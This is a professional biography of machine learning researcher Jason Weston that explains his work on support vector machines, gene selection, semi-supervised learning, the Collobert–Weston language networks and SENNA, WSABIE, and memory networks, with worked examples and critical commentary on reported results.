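# Jason Weston: A Professional Biography

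## Who is Jason Weston, and what did he contribute to kernel methods?

Jason Weston is a machine learning researcher in New York who has worked at Facebook, now Meta, since 2014. He started in the late 1990s with support vector machines, then one of the best-known methods for classifying data, and later moved to neural networks and language. His page in an online index of computer scientists' papers, *Jason Weston*, lists at least 247 papers published between 1999 and 2025.

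The dates below come from the speaker biography in *Putting together the threads of conversational AI*, Princeton University's notice for one of his talks. His Meta AI staff profile, *Jason Weston*, lists the same posts in the same order but without dates.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | PhD, Royal Holloway, University of London, and AT&T Research, New Jersey |
| 2000–2001 | Researcher, Biowulf Technologies |
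| 2002–2003 | Research scientist, Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen |
| 2003–2009 | Research staff member, NEC Labs America, Princeton |
| 2009–2014 | Research scientist, Google, New York |
| From 2014 | Facebook (now Meta), New York |

Neural networks and language models recur throughout Weston's later work. A neural network is a model made of layers of adjustable weights. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result on. Training makes many small corrections to the weights, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors. A language model scores how plausible a piece of text is or predicts the next word, and today's language models are large neural networks. Weston's first decade of papers, however, mostly concerned kernel methods.

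### Support vector machines and kernels

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Weston's tutorial *Support Vector Machine (and Statistical Learning Theory)*, from his time at NEC Labs, starts with 50 photographs of elephants and 50 of tigers. Each photograph measures 100 by 100 pixels, so a computer can treat it as a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A linear classifier divides that space in two with a flat boundary. It computes w · x + b, where x is the photograph, w is a list of 10,000 weights and b is a constant, and labels the photograph an elephant if the result is positive or a tiger if it is negative.

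With so many dimensions and so few photographs, many boundaries will separate the two groups perfectly, but many of them will do badly on new photographs. The SVM chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. If w and b are scaled so that those examples score +1 and −1, the empty strip between the classes has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Finding the widest strip then means minimizing ‖w‖² while keeping every example on its own side of the strip, so that yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for each example xᵢ with label yᵢ = +1 or −1. If the classes overlap, a "soft margin" version lets some examples fall short of 1 and adds a penalty proportional to the shortfall.

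The argument for a wide margin comes from statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had been developing since the 1960s. They proved that, with high probability, a classifier's error on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a term that grows with capacity. Capacity is roughly the number of different labellings of the data that the available boundaries could reproduce. Keeping ‖w‖ small limits capacity even in 10,000 dimensions.

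The examples on the edge of the strip are the support vectors, and in the overlapping case so are those inside it or on the wrong side. They alone fix the boundary. One could delete every other example, train again and get the same answer. The finished classifier is

f(x) = sign( Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b )

The sum runs over the training examples, and αᵢ is a weight that is zero for every example except the support vectors. K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The class of a new x therefore depends on a weighted comparison with the borderline examples.

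If K is the plain dot product, x · x′, the boundary is flat. Other kernels give curved boundaries, which some data require. For example, no straight line separates the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), in class +1, from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in class −1. To classify the first pair correctly, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must both be positive, so b must be positive. But the second pair likewise requires b to be negative.

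Now let K(x, x′) = (x · x′)². For any of the four points, K is 4 with itself and with the other point in its class, and 0 with the two points of the other class. With every αᵢ set to 1/8 and b set to 0, the output is (4 + 4)/8 = 1 for each +1 point and −1 for each −1 point, so all four lie exactly on the edge of the margin. A new point such as (2, 0.5) has output (6.25 + 6.25 − 2.25 − 2.25)/8 = 1 and is classified as +1.

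This works because, as Weston shows in the tutorial, squaring the dot product of two points gives the same result as replacing each point (x₁, x₂) with (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and taking an ordinary dot product. The middle number is √2 for one class and −√2 for the other, so a flat boundary between them is easy to find. The computer never has to write out the longer list, which matters for kernels whose list would not fit in memory. Weston gives the test error on a standard set of handwritten digits as about 8.5% for a linear SVM and about 1% for an SVM with a polynomial kernel.

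### The doctorate and the multi-class SVM

According to Princeton University, Weston's three PhD advisers were Alex Gammerman, Volodya Vovk and Vapnik. Vapnik had introduced the SVM in 1992 with Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon. He joined Royal Holloway, University of London in 1995, and the college began a research programme on SVMs that year, according to its *VC Learning Theory and Support Vector Machines*. The college names Weston among the programme's PhD students and describes the SVM software it wrote with AT&T as the first to become widely available. That description comes from a submission to a national research assessment, where a university has every reason to rate its own contribution highly. Weston co-wrote the software's 1998 manual while still a student. His co-authors included Léon Bottou, Bernhard Schölkopf and Alex Smola, and he went on publishing with all three.

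The thesis is titled *Extensions to the support vector method*, according to the *Jason Weston* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography. His papers from 1999 and 2000 suggest which extensions to the SVM he worked on: handling more than two classes, choosing which input features to keep, and "transduction", which means predicting labels for a particular set of unlabelled points that is already available.

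A standard SVM separates only two classes, but practical tasks such as reading digits can involve ten. The usual solution was to train one SVM to separate each class from all the rest, or one for each pair of classes, and then combine their outputs. Weston and Watkins (1999), in *Support Vector Machines for Multi-Class Pattern Recognition*, put all the classes into a single optimisation. Each class m has its own weights wₘ and constant bₘ, and a new example is assigned to the class with the highest score wₘ · x + bₘ. The correct class of each training example should outscore every other class by at least 2, and training keeps the sum of the ‖wₘ‖² small while penalising any shortfall. With two classes, the method reduces to the ordinary SVM.

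This method can perfectly separate some constructed datasets that the one-per-class method cannot. On six real datasets, its error rates were close to those of the older methods. It did better on vowel sounds (34.8% against 39.8% and 38.7%) and slightly worse on postal digits (9.67% against 9.36% and 8.37%). Its main benefit on real data was that it needed fewer kernel calculations, 348 on the vowel data where the older methods needed 439 and 774. Weston and Watkins concede that the theoretical advantage did not show up in their error rates, and add that Vapnik and V. Blanz had derived the same method independently. Later researchers nevertheless call it the Weston–Watkins SVM, and it became one of the standard multi-class versions.

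### Choosing genes

After his doctorate, Weston spent 2000 and 2001 at Biowulf Technologies, but papers from the time give a different affiliation. *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, a 2000 paper he wrote with Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues, lists him at Barnhill BioInformatics.com in Savannah, Georgia. In the main work of this period, Weston, Guyon, Vapnik and Stephen Barnhill, a medical doctor whose name the company bore, developed a method for finding the few genes that distinguish one kind of tissue from another.

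The raw material was data from DNA microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Such datasets have thousands of columns and only a few dozen patients. The standard approach, from Todd Golub and colleagues in 1999, scored each gene separately by the difference between its average activity in the two classes, divided by the sum of its standard deviations. A list of top genes made that way tends to repeat itself, and it misses genes that are informative only in combination. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, proposed a loop instead, which they named recursive feature elimination:

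1. Train a linear SVM on all the genes still in play.
2. Square each gene's weight wᵢ in the trained SVM and rank the genes by the result.
3. Remove the gene with the smallest square.
4. Go back to step 1, and continue until no genes remain. The last gene to go ranks first.

The square of the weight is a sensible measure because a linear SVM minimises ½‖w‖², and removing gene i changes that quantity by about ½wᵢ². Retraining between removals matters just as much. Guyon and colleagues imagine five features, A, A, B, B, B, that carry only two distinct signals. An SVM trained once might give each A a weight of 1/4 and each B a weight of 1/6, so keeping the top two would select both copies of A and lose the information in B. Removing one B and retraining raises the weight of each remaining B to 1/4, and repeating the process eventually leaves one A and one B. Discarding genes in batches is faster,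 and the team halved the list at each round on the leukaemia data.

The main results in the abstract come from leave-one-out testing, which means training on all the samples but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every sample. The paper also reports results on separate test samples, and the two kinds of evidence deserve different weight.

| Data and test | Recursive elimination with an SVM | Golub baseline |
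|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, leave-one-out | 0 errors with 2 genes | 1 error with 64 genes |
| Leukaemia, 34 separate test samples | 0 errors with 8 or 16 genes | 1 error with 64 genes |
| Colon cancer, leave-one-out, 4 genes | 98% correct | 86% correct |
| Colon cancer, 31 separate test samples | 3 errors with 8 genes | 6 errors with 16 genes |

The two-gene leukaemia result is weaker than it looks because the team picked the genes using all 72 samples, so each "left out" patient had already influenced the choice. When they picked genes from the 38 training samples alone, an SVM with two genes classified 88% of the test samples correctly. They describe another pair, found by exhaustive search, that also had zero leave-one-out error but misclassified 13 of the 34 test samples.

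The new method still does better on the separate test sets, but these are small, and the table shows each method at the gene count that worked best on those same test samples. The team's statistical test gave 84.1% confidence in the advantage in leukaemia errors, below the usual 95%, and 95.8% for colon cancer. On the leukaemia data, the choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier, since Golub's own classifier also made no test errors when it used 64 genes from the SVM's ranking.

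In the colon data, tumour samples are rich in epithelial cells and normal samples in muscle, so a program can separate them by muscle content without learning anything about cancer. When trained on 31 samples, both the SVM and the baseline ranked a smooth muscle gene first. With all 62 samples, the highest-ranked smooth muscle gene was fifth in the baseline's list and 41st in the SVM's. The team attributed the difference to the support vectors, because these borderline samples included tumours with a lot of muscle and normal tissue with little, for which muscle content is misleading. Relying on unusual samples also makes the SVM method sensitive to mislabelled ones.

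The loop also works with kernels. The team tested it with a degree-2 polynomial kernel on a checkerboard version of the four-point problem above, with 50 columns of random noise alongside the two real ones. Given 40 training examples, it picked out the two real columns in 28 of 30 trials.

### Learning from unlabelled data in Tübingen

Labels were scarce in all of this work, and Weston studied this problem at the Max Planck Institute in 2002 and 2003. Labelling data usually takes a person's time, whereas unlabelled web pages, images and gene sequences are easy to collect. He had co-written a paper on transduction with Olivier Chapelle and Vapnik in 1999, and in 2002 he, Chapelle and Schölkopf published kernels for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

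*Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, a 2003 paper Weston wrote with Dengyong Zhou, Olivier Bousquet, Thomas Navin Lal and Schölkopf, states the idea most clearly. It assumes that points probably share a label if they are close together, or if they lie in the same cluster or along the same curve. The paper illustrates this with two interlocking crescents of points, each with a single labelled point. An SVM uses only the two labelled points and draws a boundary that cuts across the crescents, while a person who sees all the points would give each crescent one label.

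Their algorithm gets that answer by letting labels spread. It first measures the similarity of every pair of points, Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. It sets each point's similarity to itself to zero, so that no point can reinforce its own label, and rescales the similarities into a matrix S. It then repeats one update:

F(t + 1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y

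Y records the known labels, with a row for each point and a column for each class, and F holds the current scores in the same layout. At each step, a point takes a share α of its score from its neighbours and the rest from its original label, if it had one. This α is a single number between 0 and 1, set to 0.99 in the experiments, and is unrelated to the αᵢ of the SVM. Labels spread from neighbour to neighbour along each crescent until the scores settle, and each point then takes the class with its highest score. The settled scores do not depend on the starting values, and one can compute them directly, up to a constant factor, as (I − αS)⁻¹Y, where I is the identity matrix.

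Zhou and colleagues tested this on 3,874 images of the handwritten digits 1 to 4 and on 3,970 newsgroup posts about cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey, with between 4 and 50 labelled examples. On the digits it clearly beat an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the labelled examples, and also beat a closely related label-spreading method by Xiaojin Zhu and colleagues. On the newsgroup posts Zhu's method was very good with 4 labels, poor with 10, and somewhat better than theirs as the number grew further. The competing methods all ran at their best settings, which someone with only a few labels could not reliably find.

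Weston applied kernel methods to proteins with the computational biologists Christina Leslie and William Stafford Noble. dblp lists their 2002 paper on kernels for comparing protein sequences and a 2003 paper on using unlabelled proteins to help classify others. The three kept publishing together until 2011, well after Weston had left Tübingen for NEC Labs and taken up neural networks.

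## What did Weston and Collobert show about language at NEC Labs?

Weston came to NEC Labs America in Princeton in 2003 as a kernel researcher. Ronan Collobert, who had written his doctorate in Paris, arrived a year later. Their first step away from the standard SVM was unrelated to language. By 2008 they had built a neural network that labelled the words of English sentences with almost no hand-made rules and learned most of its information about words from unlabelled Wikipedia text.

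### Giving up convexity

Training an SVM is a convex problem, which means that the function it minimizes is shaped like a bowl. Any sensible method that keeps going downhill will reach the one lowest value. A neural network's function has many separate valleys, and training can stop in any of them. In the 1990s this was a strong argument for SVMs. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (2006), Collobert, Sinz, Weston and Léon Bottou argued that convexity also had a drawback. Bottou, Weston's co-author on the 1998 SVM manual, was by then at NEC Labs too.

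The drawback of the soft-margin penalty is the number of support vectors it produces. For an example with label y = ±1 and classifier output f(x), let z = y·f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. The penalty is the "hinge loss", max(0, 1 − z), so an example far on the wrong side, with z = −5, has a loss of 6. Every misclassified example is a support vector, so on noisy data the number of support vectors grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the best achievable error is 10%, about 20% of a large training set will end up as support vectors, and training becomes very slow.

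The NEC team replaced the hinge with a "ramp loss", which stops rising once z falls below a chosen value s. With s = −1, the loss on any example is at most 2. Because the loss is flat below s, a small shift in the boundary doesn't change the loss on a badly misclassified example, so that example drops out of the solution.

The new cost function is not convex, but it is the sum of a convex part and a concave part (shaped like an upside-down bowl). The algorithm replaces the concave part with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting problem with ordinary SVM methods, and repeats. The function's value falls each round until it settles, though not necessarily at the lowest possible value.

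On the Adult dataset, with 32,562 training examples, the ramp loss cut the number of support vectors from 11,347 to 4,588, while the error went from 15.1% to 15.0%. On digits with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted, it cut the number of support vectors from 3,317 to 601 with no change in error. When the team started the procedure from an SVM trained on part of the data, training ran more than four times faster on Adult and more than twice as fast on the digits.

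The same trick helped more with transduction, or learning with unlabelled points, which Weston had worked on since 1999. Convex methods for it could handle only a few hundred examples, whereas Collobert and colleagues used 40,000 unlabelled digits alongside 1,000 labelled ones. The gain in accuracy depended on how scarce labels were. With 1,000 labelled news articles, adding 9,500 unlabelled ones reduced the error only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

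Weston's Meta AI staff profile and Princeton University biography both mention a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without naming the paper. The award was for this paper, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Empirical Inference Award* (2006) notice lists as the best paper of the 2006 conference.

The method was still an SVM, but its inventors had shown that a non-convex problem could be faster to solve than a convex one. They ended by urging researchers not to let the popularity of convex methods put them off alternatives, of which neural networks were the obvious one. In 2018 Collobert and Weston told Facebook, by then their employer, that they had shared an office at NEC and that Collobert had been "successfully brainwashing" Weston to give up SVMs for neural networks. Both wanted to be able to talk to their computers, but neither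 had any experience in language processing.

### Language processing in 2008

Researchers had divided the analysis of text into separate tasks, four of which matter here:

- **Part-of-speech tagging** labels each word as a plural noun, an adverb and so on.
- **Chunking** marks out phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases.
- **Named entity recognition** finds the names of people, places and companies.
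- **Semantic role labelling** works out who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten.

Each task had its own system. Its designers chose a long list of features by hand, using linguistic intuition and trial and error, and gave them to a simple classifier, often a linear SVM. For semantic roles, the features might include the path from a word to the verb in a parse tree (a diagram of the sentence's grammar), the word's position relative to the verb, and whether the sentence was active or passive. The parse tree came from a parser, which used the output of a part-of-speech tagger, so a tagging mistake could spoil every later stage.

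### The 2008 network, step by step

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) used the same general network design for every task and learned the features through training. They considered semantic role labeling the hardest of these tasks.

1. **Look up the words.** A table holds a list of numbers for each of the 30,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They tried lists of 15, 50 and 100 numbers. Such a list is an embedding, and training adjusts it like any other weight. Two small extra tables encode each word's distance from the verb in question and from the word that needs a label.
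2. **Convolve.** The network applies one set of weights to every run of three neighbouring words. "The cat sat on the mat" has four such runs, and each gives 100 numbers.
3. **Take the maximum.** For each of the 100 positions, the network keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the sentence. A sentence of any length thus becomes 100 numbers, and a word far from the verb can still affect the result.
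4. **Classify.** A further layer of 100 units and an output layer turn these numbers into a probability for each possible role.

The network repeats this for every word and every verb. For tagging and chunking, which are easier, it uses a fixed window of five words instead of a convolution over the whole sentence.

Each task has its own upper layers, but all the tasks share the word table. To train the network, Weston and Collobert pick a task, pick a random example from its data, make a small correction to the weights, and move on to the next task. A correction made for chunking changes the embeddings that semantic role labelling uses. The tasks don't need to share examples, so each can use a different dataset.

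### Learning from text with one word replaced

One of the tasks needed no human labels. Collobert and Weston took windows of 11 words from 631 million words of Wikipedia, and made a false copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. They then trained a language model to score the real window above the false one, using the loss

Σₛ Σ_w max(0, 1 − f(s) + f(sʷ))

Here, s is a real window of text, sʷ is the same window with its middle word replaced by w, and f is the network's score. The sums run over all windows and all words in the dictionary, though in practice each training step samples one window and one word.

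For example, if s is the five-word window "the cat drank the milk" and w is "Tuesday", then sʷ is "the cat Tuesday the milk". Suppose the untrained network scores them 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is max(0, 1 − 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.7, and training adjusts the weights, including the embeddings of all the words involved, to raise the first score and lower the second. If the scores later reach 1.5 and 0.2, the loss is max(0, −0.3) = 0, and the pair no longer changes the weights. This is the SVM's hinge loss again, applied to the difference between two scores.

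Sometimes the random word fits the sentence. If w is "spilled" and sʷ scores 1.4, the loss is 0.9, and training lowers the score of a good sentence. But "spilled" also appears in similar real windows, and training on those raises the score again. Words that can fill the same gaps get similar corrections and end up with similar embeddings. After training, the words nearest to "france" included Spain, Italy and Russia, and those nearest to "xbox" included PlayStation and Dreamcast.

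Earlier neural language models estimated the probability of the next word, which meant scoring every word in the dictionary so that the probabilities added up to one. The ranking loss needs only two scores. It also lets the model use the words on both sides of the gap.

The next table gives the share of words with the wrong semantic role when each embedding had 50 numbers.

| Trained together | Word error |
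|---|---|
| Semantic roles alone | 17.33% |
| With named entities | 17.29% |
| With part-of-speech tags | 16.57% |
| With chunks | 16.39% |
| With related words from WordNet, a hand-built database | 15.17% |
| With the language model | 14.30% |
| With tags, chunks, named entities and the language model | 14.44% |

Most of the improvement came from the language model, and adding the three labelled tasks to it made the result slightly worse. Collobert and Weston wrote that every joint experiment beat training on semantic roles alone, but in their own figures, adding named entities raised the error from 16.54% to 16.67% when each word was represented by 15 numbers.

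They compared their word error rate of 14.30% with 16.54% for a leading system based on parse trees, and called their result state of the art. It was the best of their 33 results on the test data, so it slightly overstates how well their method worked. The bigger weakness was that most of the field did not use word error for this task, which they acknowledged in a footnote.

### What the 2011 article added

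In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston, Bottou, Michael Karlen, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Pavel Kuksa evaluated the method on the field's standard tests. Weston had moved to Google by the time the paper appeared.

The article also introduced a new training method. The 2008 network labelled each word independently, although labels constrain one another. For example, a word cannot be in the middle of a noun phrase if no noun phrase has begun. The new version learns a score for each pair of consecutive labels, adds these to the scores for the individual words, and picks the sequence with the highest total. On semantic role labelling, this change alone raised the score from 55.40 to 70.99.

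The team also enlarged the language model, training it for about four weeks on Wikipedia and three more on Wikipedia plus 221 million words of Reuters news. They then copied its embeddings into a new network for each task. The scores below are the percentage of words tagged correctly for part-of-speech tagging and F1 for the other three tasks. F1 combines the share of predicted segments that are correct with the share of true segments found, and a perfect score is 100.

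| Task | Network without pretrained embeddings | Network with pretrained embeddings | Comparison system | SENNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.24 | 97.29 |
| Chunking | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.29 | 94.32 |
| Named entities | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.31 | 89.59 |
| Semantic roles | 70.99 | 74.15 | 77.92 | 75.49 |

Pretrained embeddings closed more than four-fifths of the gap to the comparison systems on the first three tasks, but less than half of it on semantic roles. The network was therefore well behind on the task for which Collobert and Weston had claimed the state of the art in 2008, though this comparison used the standard measure and a stronger competing system. Adding a parse tree raised the network's score to 76.06, while the competing system used six parse trees.

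Collobert and colleagues chose well-established comparison systems that, except for the semantic role system, avoided outside labelled data. Other published systems had already scored slightly higher, reaching 97.33 on part-of-speech tagging and 95.23 on chunking.

SENNA, in the last column, is the free software from the project. The team had tried to avoid hand-made features, but they added a few to build it, such as word endings for tagging and a list of 8,000 names for named entities. SENNA narrowly beat the comparison systems on three of the four tasks, and its main practical advantage was speed. It labelled the semantic roles in the test set in 51 seconds, while the rival system took 6,253.

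The team reported that multitask learning, named in the 2008 paper's subtitle, brought marginal gains or none. Training the tasks together raised the score for part-of-speech tagging from 97.20 to 97.22 and for chunking from 93.63 to 94.10, but lowered it for named entities from 88.67 to 88.62. The team trained SENNA's networks separately.

### Reception and the Test of Time Award

In an interview for NEC's *From the Frontline of the Research on Machine Learning in the US*, Collobert recalls that the language model took more than six months to get working. He and Weston would normally have stopped an experiment that showed nothing after two weeks, but the first successful run lasted two months because they had forgotten about it.

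They had presented a first version at the 2007 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference for language researchers. Several people in the audience argued with them afterwards, and the paper was cited 68 times in ten years. In their answers to Facebook, Collobert and Weston accept part of the blame because they had used the wrong metric. They attribute the rest to the audience's investment in hand-made features, which the new approach threatened to make unnecessary. The audience at ICML in 2008 was friendlier and asked about the embeddings. The longer article, written in 2009, took two years to get published. This is Collobert and Weston's own account, given a decade later, after their approach had succeeded, and the critics might have put more weight on the metric.

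By then the group had broken up. According to Collobert, Weston and Bottou left NEC for personal reasons. Collobert went to the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, and Facebook later hired all three.

In 2018, ICML gave its Test of Time Award to Collobert and Weston's 2008 paper. The award does not cover the 2011 journal article, which had four more authors. According to CIFAR's *Leon Bottou* profile, Bottou won a separate Test of Time Award that year from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, for a paper on large-scale learning.

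### Was it pretraining and fine-tuning?

Weston now presents this work as an early example of pretraining and fine-tuning, which means training a model on plentiful unlabelled text and then adjusting it on a smaller labelled task. His Bluesky profile lists it as "Pretrain+SFT: NLP from Scratch (2011)", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

One could push the date back to 2008, with some care. In that year's paper, Collobert and Weston trained the language model alone for about a week, then used its word table as the starting point for the joint experiments. This was pretraining, but it takes up only one sentence of the paper, and the abstract describes a network trained jointly on all the tasks. The 2011 article presents the two stages as its main method and uses "fine-tuned" in the modern sense. The team also found that fine-tuning the pretrained embeddings during supervised training,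 rather than freezing them, raised scores for semantic roles from 72.24 to 76.06 and for named entities from 88.79 to 89.59, but lowered the chunking score from 94.45 to 94.32.

In both years, only the table of word embeddings carried over from the language model. The layers that combine words into phrases and sentences started from random weights for each task. The table held most of the network's weights, but it gave a word like "bank" the same embedding whether the sentence was about a river or money. The network had to learn the difference from each task's labelled examples.

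Both papers acknowledge that much of the method had precedents. Yoshua Bengio and Réjean Ducharme had built a neural language model with a word look-up table by 2001. Rich Caruana had proposed multitask learning in 1993. Rie Ando and Tong Zhang had used unlabelled text as an extra task in 2005, with linear models, and other groups had pretrained neural networks layer by layer in 2006 and 2007. Collobert and Weston added a language model built to produce good embeddings, and evidence that these embeddings improved results on several language tasks. Sebastian Ruder (2018), in *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing*, credits them with the first use of multitask learning in neural networks for language and with pioneering pretrained embeddings.

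The pair also told Facebook that the 2008 paper contained "a kind of attention approach". Attention lets a network select the relevant parts of its input. They probably meant the maximum step. A plot of two examples in the 2011 article shows that the values this step keeps come mostly from around the verb and the word being labelled. Unlike attention in today's language models, though, the step doesn't explicitly compare words with each other.

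Pretraining a whole language model came later. Ruder traces the proposal to Andrew Dai and Quoc Le in 2015, and in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* he describes the main change of 2018 as the move from initialising a network's first layer to pretraining all of it. Slides from Berkeley's CS 288 course, *Inference-Time Compute and “Reasoning” Models* (2026), list the current steps: pretrain on a large collection of documents, fine-tune on instructions paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. This produces one model that writes text in answer to any request, whereas SENNA was a set of separate networks, each of which could only assign labels from a fixed list.

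In the 2011 project, the language model took seven weeks to train, while the supervised stage took between an hour and three days. This division of effort, at least, already looked modern. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats Yann LeCun's comparison of learning to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk of the cake and supervised learning is the icing.

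## What did he build at Google and in his first decade at Facebook?

Weston moved to Google's New York office in 2009. His Google papers are mostly about ranking, which means finding the few best labels, facts or videos in a very large set of candidates. He continued to use embeddings, as he had at NEC, but applied them to much more than words.

### Images and labels in one space

With Samy Bengio and Nicolas Usunier, Weston built an image labeller called WSABIE (pronounced "wasabi") that embeds pictures and labels in the same space. A photograph of a dolphin should land close to the label "dolphin". *WSABIE* explains that the system first counts how often each of 10,000 types of small patch occurs in an image. A matrix V turns these counts, x, into a shorter list, typically of 100 numbers. Each label i has its own list Wᵢ of the same length, and its score is the dot product Wᵢ · Vx. The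 system ranks the labels by score.

People look only at the top of such a list, so moving the right label from second place to first matters more than moving it from 1,002nd to 1,001st. If k wrong labels outrank the right one, the loss is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows quickly at first and then slowly. Finding k exactly would require scoring every label at every training step, so WSABIE draws wrong labels at random until one scores above the right label, or less than 1 below it. If this takes N draws from Y labels, k is roughly (Y − 1)/N.

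Suppose there are 15,952 labels. If the first wrong label drawn outscores the right one, the estimate of k is 15,951 and the loss weight is about 10.3. If it takes 1,000 draws to find one that does, the estimate is 15 and the weight is about 3.3. Training then raises the right label's score and lowers that wrong label's score in proportion to the weight.

On ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, WSABIE's top label was correct 4.03% of the time, compared with 2.27% for a method that used a separate linear classifier for each label. On about 10 million web images with 109,444 labels, the figures were 1.03% and 0.52%. These tests are strict, since "frog" counts as wrong when the official label is "toad". Better image features and a combination of ten models raised accuracy on ImageNet to 10.03%.

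Most of the gain in accuracy came from the ranking loss. When trained with the same loss, the separate linear classifiers scored 4.25% on ImageNet, slightly better than WSABIE. The shared space mainly saved memory. On the web data, WSABIE needed 82 MB, while the linear classifiers needed 8.2 GB. In *Large Scale Image Annotation*, a post on Google's research blog, Weston and Bengio (2011) pointed out that a system this small could run on a laptop or a phone.

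*Large scale image annotation* (Weston, Bengio and Usunier, 2010), an earlier version of this work, won a best paper award at ECML, a European machine learning conference. Weston's biographies mention the award without naming the paper, but a conference attendee's post, *Random Picks from ECML/PKDD 2010* (2010), lists it as one of four best papers that year.

### The Emmy and the knowledge base

Weston shared in an engineering Emmy that YouTube won for "personalized recommendation engines for video discovery". The National Academy of Television Arts & Sciences announced the award in August 2013, and its *65th Award Recipients* (2013) also lists Netflix, Amazon, TiVo and John Hey of Adobe as winners. Weston's Princeton University biography describes him as part of the YouTube team, but doesn't specify what he did on it.

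*Label Partitioning For Sublinear Ranking* (Weston, Makadia and Yee, 2013) suggests the kind of problem he worked on. It describes a way to speed up recommenders that are too slow because they score every item in turn. The method sorts users into groups beforehand and gives each group a short list of candidates, so the recommender scores only those. Leaving out items that often rank high by mistake can also improve accuracy. The third author, Hector Yee, was a recommendation engineer at Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

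Weston also worked with Antoine Bordes, then at a French university, on embeddings for knowledge bases, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, by Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, introduced TransE, a method that treats a relation as a step from one embedding to another. Training adjusts the embeddings so that Paris plus "capital of" lands near France. To guess a missing fact, the program takes the step and looks for the nearest item. The team trained it on 17 million facts about a million items. The method's simplicity also limits it, because a single step from "France" along "has city" can reach only one point, while France has many cities.

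### Memory networks

Weston joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's year-old lab, in 2014. At FAIR, he and Bordes started working with Sumit Chopra on a weakness of recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size list of numbers, so early details tend to fade. The LSTM, a popular variant, has extra parts for retaining information, but it also handled distant facts poorly.

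Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, proposed keeping each fact in a separate slot and learning how to look it up. Their design has four components:

1. **I (input)** converts incoming text into an internal form.
2. **G (generalization)** updates the memory. In the version they built, it simply puts each new sentence in the next empty slot.
3. **O (output)** finds the memories relevant to a question.
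4. **R (response)** turns these into an answer.

In their example, Joe picks up the milk, travels to the office, leaves the milk and goes to the bathroom. To answer "Where is the milk now?", O compares the question with every stored sentence and selects "Joe left the milk". It then searches again, using both the question and that sentence, and selects "Joe travelled to the office". R scores every word in the system's vocabulary against the question and the two sentences, and "office" gets the highest score.

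On the hardest questions of this type, the memory network was right 99.9% of the time and an LSTM 29.0%. The comparison was uneven, because the memory network was trained with labels showing which sentences held the answer, while the LSTM was trained with only the answers. The team also loaded 14 million facts extracted from the web into a simpler version that did a single lookup. Grouping similar words and searching only the matching groups made it 80 times faster than searching every fact, and the F1 score fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

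Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, 20 sets of questions that test what such systems can do, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. A program resembling a text adventure game moves characters and objects around to generate short stories with questions. Each task tests one skill, such as counting, negation or combining two facts, and a system must score at least 95% after training on 1,000 questions to pass. The original memory network averaged 75%, below the 79% of an SVM system that used SENNA, Weston's software from NEC. A version that could vary its number of lookups and take account of word order averaged 93%.

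### Learning from answers alone

The original memory network had trouble learning unless the data marked which sentences supported each answer, and few real datasets do. It picked one best sentence at each lookup. A small change in the weights usually leaves that pick unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust them. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) replaced the pick with a weighted blend of all the sentences. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of New York University wrote the paper with Arthur Szlam, Weston and Rob Fergus of Facebook.

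Each sentence i now has two embeddings, mᵢ for matching it to the question and cᵢ for the content it contributes. The question has an embedding u. One lookup, or "hop", consists of two calculations:

pᵢ = softmax(uᵀmᵢ)

o = Σ pᵢcᵢ

uᵀmᵢ is the dot product of the question and sentence i. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. o is the average of the contents, weighted by these numbers. The network adds o to u, uses the sum as the question for the next hop, and outputs an answer word after the last hop. Every step is smooth, so training can use the error in the answer to adjust all the network's parameters.

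The next table shows where a trained network put its weight for a bAbI question, "Where is the milk?", whose answer is the hallway.

| Sentence in the story (reworded) | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John put the milk down. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| John picked the milk up again. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sandra returned to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| John walked to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
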